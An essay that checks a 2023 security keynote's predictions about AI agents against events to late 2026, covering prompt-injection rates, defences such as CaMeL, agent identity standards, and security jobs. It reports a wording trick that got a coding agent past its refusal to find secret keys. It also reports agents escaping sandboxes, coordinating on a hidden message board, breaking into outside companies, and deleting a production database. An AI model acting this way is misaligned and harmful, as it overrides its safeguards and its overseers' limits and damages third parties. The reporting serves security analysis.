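AI has reached the first two stages of Markstedter's iPhone comparison. Insecure products are in wide use, and people keep breaking them. Vendors also now patch quickly, pay bounties and change risky defaults, roughly as jailbreakers forced Apple to do.

The measurements are also partly encouraging. When Anthropic previewed its Claude browser agent in August 2025, injected instructions succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, against an attacker that adapted its attempts, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Real attackers are often less skilled than Anthropic's test attacker, but they can send many emails, and at a 1% success rate, ten of every thousand hostile emails would work.

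Low reported attack success rates can also mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Attacks are also becoming cheaper. At Black Hat 2026, Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA presented a small open model they had trained to break into AI agents. It succeeded 66.1% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 68.2% of the time.

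The comparison with the iPhone fails when it comes to patches. When Apple fixes a bug in a program, the attack that used it stops working. When Microsoft fixed the Copilot Studio flaw, it blocked the prompts that Sharbat had used, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury argued that an attacker could reword the same request. His colleague Marina Simakov had shown that a small change in wording can be enough. Cursor refused to look for secret keys, then found them once she called them something else.

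Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved that by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation because they read everything as one sequence. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly says that one can't "solve" this problem and move on.

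Engineers can still harden the software around the model. Novee's researchers blamed the harness, the ordinary code that gives an agent its tools and permissions, which a vendor can repair like any other program. Lynch's colleague Rich Harang advised designers to assume that an attacker will get control of the model and to limit what it can then do. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system based on this principle. One model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted material, and ordinary code checks where each piece of data came from before letting the system act. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

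That is the closest thing yet to the sandbox Apple put around applications in 2008, a year after the first iPhone, but it is far from universal. In October 2026, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a text file could still mislead agents. That year the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, advised against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, and thought human oversight would not be enough. This is the first of the two choices Markstedter had offered her audience, which was to show that such agents are too risky. Following the advice would also rule out many of the agents that companies most want.

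### A Ghidra for models

The tools Markstedter wanted for inspecting AI models are harder to build than Ghidra was. Ghidra works because every machine instruction has a defined meaning, but there is no reference for what any of the billions of numbers in a model stands for.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a partial answer, a method called circuit tracing. It replaces parts of a model with a more readable stand-in and maps which internal concepts led to a particular word of the output. Two months later, the company helped release a free version for small open models. The method came from an AI company's research team, not from the security community that, according to SC Media, Markstedter had challenged. It is also much more limited than Ghidra. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few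 dozen words could take hours to analyze.

Limited access is another obstacle for reverse engineers. They can buy a phone and take its software apart at home, but the strongest commercial models run on their makers' servers, where outsiders can do little more than send them questions. The security researchers who broke agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so without seeing inside the model. They studied the agents' tools, permissions and default settings, which reverse engineers already know how to do.

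## The predictions about agents, access and jobs, tested to December 2026

### Agents inside companies

None of the four prototypes Markstedter named in 2023 became the agent that companies now use. BabyAGI's creator moved the original code to an archive in 2024, and AgentGPT's makers turned to web scraping. AutoGPT's developers raised $12 million in October 2023 and rebuilt it as a platform where people assemble agents from ready-made blocks. Adept never released ACT-1 widely. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team, and licensed its technology. In March 2025, Luan's group at Amazon released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser.

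Larger companies followed the early prototypes with products of their own. Salesforce put Agentforce on general sale in October 2024, the same month Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, followed in January 2025. Ordinary business use came later. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey, reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Coding agents are a large part of this use, and about a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could now build it themselves.

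Infosecurity Magazine paraphrased Markstedter as expecting the market to take off within months. That was too early, since even the first big commercial launches came 14 months after the talk. The "next few years" in Gately's report referred to threat models, but it's a fair test of adoption too, because agents can hardly disrupt a company's threat model before the company uses them. On that time scale she was right, at least about large companies.

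The delay came about because the models of 2023 could complete only short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. GPT-4, the strongest public model when Markstedter spoke, had a horizon of about five minutes, so an AutoGPT user who gave it a day's work was asking far too much. By March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the horizon had been doubling about every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are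 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast but had become harder to measure.

A horizon of 16 hours would not mean that a company could leave an agent alone for that long. METR compares the agent to a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the company, working on a well-specified task that a computer can mark. Much office work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that at an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks AI handles in those companies' own work. Models also do worse where the job calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Over a year, though, the newest models had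 improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing the "super-smart workforce" that Markstedter said companies wanted. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer's ordinary programs. Adept had set out to build an agent that could do more or less that.

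These are very large gains, but an employer whose agent fails on more than half of its freelance projects still has to pay someone to check the work. Markstedter was right that agents would arrive and become useful. An agent workforce that needs no supervision has not arrived, though at this rate of improvement it would be unwise to assume it is far off.

### Who the agent is, and what it may do

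Markstedter didn't say when identity and access management would be rethought. Serious work on it began in 2025, mostly because the older arrangements gave agents somebody else's identity. An agent that logs in with an employee's password has all of that employee's access, and the company's records attribute the agent's actions to the employee. An agent that shares a key with other programs is even harder to trace.

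Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in May 2025. It gives each agent its own identity in the company's directory of employee accounts, so an administrator can see, limit and switch off the agent. That October, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper recommending that agents act for people by delegation rather than impersonation. In delegation, the employee approves the agent, and the login system issues a temporary credential that names both and lists what the agent may do. The application checks that list before carrying out a request. The foundation thought existing standards could handle this inside one company, but saw gaps where an agent uses other companies' systems or passes work to other agents.

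OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025 that ranked abuse of identity and privilege third. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to agents. So the profession had done the rethinking Markstedter asked for and had developed products and draft guidance, but a settled standard was still some way off.

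Companies' practice lagged behind. SailPoint, which sells identity software, surveyed IT professionals in 2025 and found that 80% of companies using agents had seen them do something unintended. At 39%, an agent had got into systems it had no permission to use, and only 44% had policies for governing agents. A 2026 survey by Teleport, which sells access controls, found that 70% of respondents gave AI systems more access than they would give a person in the same job. Among respondents who said their AI had too much access, 76% reported security incidents, compared with 17% of those who kept access to the minimum. Both companies profit from alarming numbers, and careless companies may have more incidents for other reasons. But the results fit Markstedter's worry that a useful agent would end up with access to everything.

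Some researchers think the whole approach is wrong to compare agents to people. SC Media (2026) reported several such arguments from the week of Black Hat 2026, including one that Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian made at the neighbouring BSides Las Vegas conference. Administrators once named their servers and maintained them for years, but later learned to delete and replace them routinely. McDaniel wanted them to treat agents, which may exist for only a few minutes, the same way. He said that companies give agents keys much as they give staff passwords, without checking what the agent is trying to do, and argued that "nothing that's not human should have a password."

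At Black Hat, Ben Hanson of Zenity argued that limiting privileges isn't enough. "Privilege is a volume knob", he said, whereas agency has at least eight separate controls, including what information the agent trusts, what it intends and what it does. His example was a coding agent in Cursor that had deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The system checked that the agent was allowed to delete, but not whether deleting had anything to do with the task.

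Hanson's example is strong because it shows a limit that no identity standard removes. Even a perfect record of who the agent is and what it may do would not have saved the database if the agent was allowed to delete it. Identity may still be the right place to start, because an agent without permission to delete backups could not have deleted them, whatever it intended. McDaniel's complaint is also closer to Markstedter's position than it sounds, since Markstedter had asked for new rules because the old ones assumed a person or a fixed program. She compared an agent to a gullible colleague to frighten people out of trusting it.

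Markstedter had told her audience to either prove all-access agents too risky or make them safe. Many companies have instead deployed agents with some of the access held back. In its survey for August 2026, VentureBeat asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether any changes to their live systems could go ahead on automated checks alone, without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% allowed this for certain changes or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different mix of respondents. Still, the 56% may require human review for other changes, and the remaining 44% did not plan to allow any without it.

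The middle course can also be more precise than "less access". Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI, also at BSides, recommended splitting a job among several models with narrow tasks and assuming that an attacker will eventually manipulate one of them. She built on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent reads strangers' emails and can look up customer records but cannot send anything, an attacker who hides an instruction in an email has no obvious way to steal the records. The attacker could still use the agent to do damage inside the company, and the agent would be less useful.

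Markstedter's choice concerned agents with access to everything. The most practical answer so far has been to refuse them that access, an option that she left out and many companies took. It could be counted as a version of her second choice, since limiting an agent is a way to make it safe. Her choice holds up better as a warning, because Teleport's figures suggest that many companies that intend to limit their agents have not done so.

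### When the agent is the intruder

Markstedter also predicted that AI would turn threat models upside down. The conference programme is a rough guide to how far researchers' attention has moved. Forrester found that many of the 2023 sessions already focused heavily on AI. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) sorted 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 into fixed categories and found that the share discussing AI rose by ten percentage points in a year. Talks that combined AI with attack rose from 23 to 47, while those on AI and defence fell from 19 to 17. Semgrep, a security company that sponsored the events, pooled Black Hat with DEF CON and BSides Las Vegas, so the ten-point rise is for all three conferences together. Talks on identity platforms increased at Black Hat in particular.

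The World Economic Forum's survey for January 2026 is more direct evidence of what companies have changed than a conference programme, which reflects the interests of researchers and reviewers. The survey found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. That is a big shift in ordinary practice, although an assessment can be anything from a serious threat model to a basic form.

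In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Few threat models had allowed for this kind of incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack over several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, though they were supposedly isolated from each other, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

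Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic gives these outcomes:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
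- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models genuinely mistook real targets for simulated ones. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond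 the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

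Markstedter partly foresaw this. In her account, an agent can act unpredictably without an attacker's involvement, and one of her examples was an agent that downloads malicious code while trying to solve a security problem. The deleted database in Hanson's talk is very close to what she feared, since broad access and an unpredictable route to a goal were enough to cause the harm. But in the scenarios that reporters recorded, the victim is the company that uses the agent, and the worst scenarios start with an outsider who plants instructions or code. None involves an agent breaking into another company as a way to finish its work.

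A company that followed the keynote would list its agents in its threat model as things to protect and as routes an attacker might take. After 2026 it also has to list them as possible attackers, along with the agents of companies it has never dealt with. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by managing the permissions of OpenAI's agents.

Commentators disagree about how new this is. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, called the OpenAI case more about containment than about an attacker, and argued that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Gebru and Bender (2026), in an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, also blame poor security, and say that talk of a runaway model shifts blame from the company to its product. They have a point about responsibility, and Anthropic believes that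 none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the models' behaviour also matters, because the same open connection would have done much less harm with a model that stopped to check whether its target was real.

"Upside down" therefore overstated the change in defences, most of which are familiar, but was about right for the change in whom to defend against. The three years since the keynote are a reasonable fit for "the next few years".

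### Growth without many new jobs

In Crouse's transcript, Markstedter predicts that AI "will significantly increase our market cap", and spending on security has grown since. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and, in July 2025, forecast $213 billion for that year and $240 billion for 2026. The same month, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy CyberArk, which manages privileged accounts, for about $25 billion, and gave the need to secure AI agents' identities as one of its reasons. Much of the growth in spending would probably have happened without AI, because cloud computing, ransomware and regulation also push security budgets up.

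The security workforce did not keep pace. ISC2, the main professional association for security staff, estimated that it grew by 8.7% worldwide in 2023 and hardly at all in 2024, when it stood at about 5.5 million. Respondents to its survey blamed tight budgets more than AI. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 29% between 2024 and 2034, much faster than jobs in general, but this is also a forecast, so it can't confirm Markstedter's.

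In ISC2's 2025 workforce study, 41% of respondents named AI as a skill their teams needed, ahead of cloud security at 36%. This supports her claim that demand for the skills she recommended would rise. It is much weaker support for her claim that security professionals with AI skills could replace those without, because the survey measured skills shortages and did not track whether individual workers lost their jobs to people with those skills. Employers short of AI skills may also train their existing staff.

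Her reassurance about jobs looks weakest for entry-level work. In a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for signs of attack, junior analysts typically start by sorting alerts and closing the false ones. Vendors now sell agents that do this. In an ISC2 survey in 2025, 52% of respondents thought AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% expected it to create new kinds of junior jobs or raise demand for them. But 44% said AI tools had not yet affected their hiring, so these views were largely expectations. In May 2025 CrowdStrike, a leading security company, announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, 5% of its workforce, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, told staff that AI "flattens our hiring curve". Companies sometimes credit AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, but CrowdStrike was cutting staff while its sales were growing.

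Markstedter had said only that AI "might not" replace her listeners, and for experienced people that has held up so far. But if agents take over sorting alerts, junior analysts with AI skills will have fewer chances to use those skills, and the industry will have to find another way to train the senior people it says it lacks.

### AI on the phone

Her forecast that AI would soon be native to operating systems and phones was one of her few predictions for which "soon" proved accurate. Google put a small language model, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel 8 Pro in December 2023, four months after the talk, and Samsung made AI features the main selling point of its Galaxy S24 the next month. Apple followed in October 2024 with Apple Intelligence, which runs a model of about 3 billion parameters on the device, and in 2025 it let other developers build that model into their own applications. Phones still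 send harder requests to larger models on servers. This was probably her safest prediction, since phone makers had been adding machine learning to their products for years.
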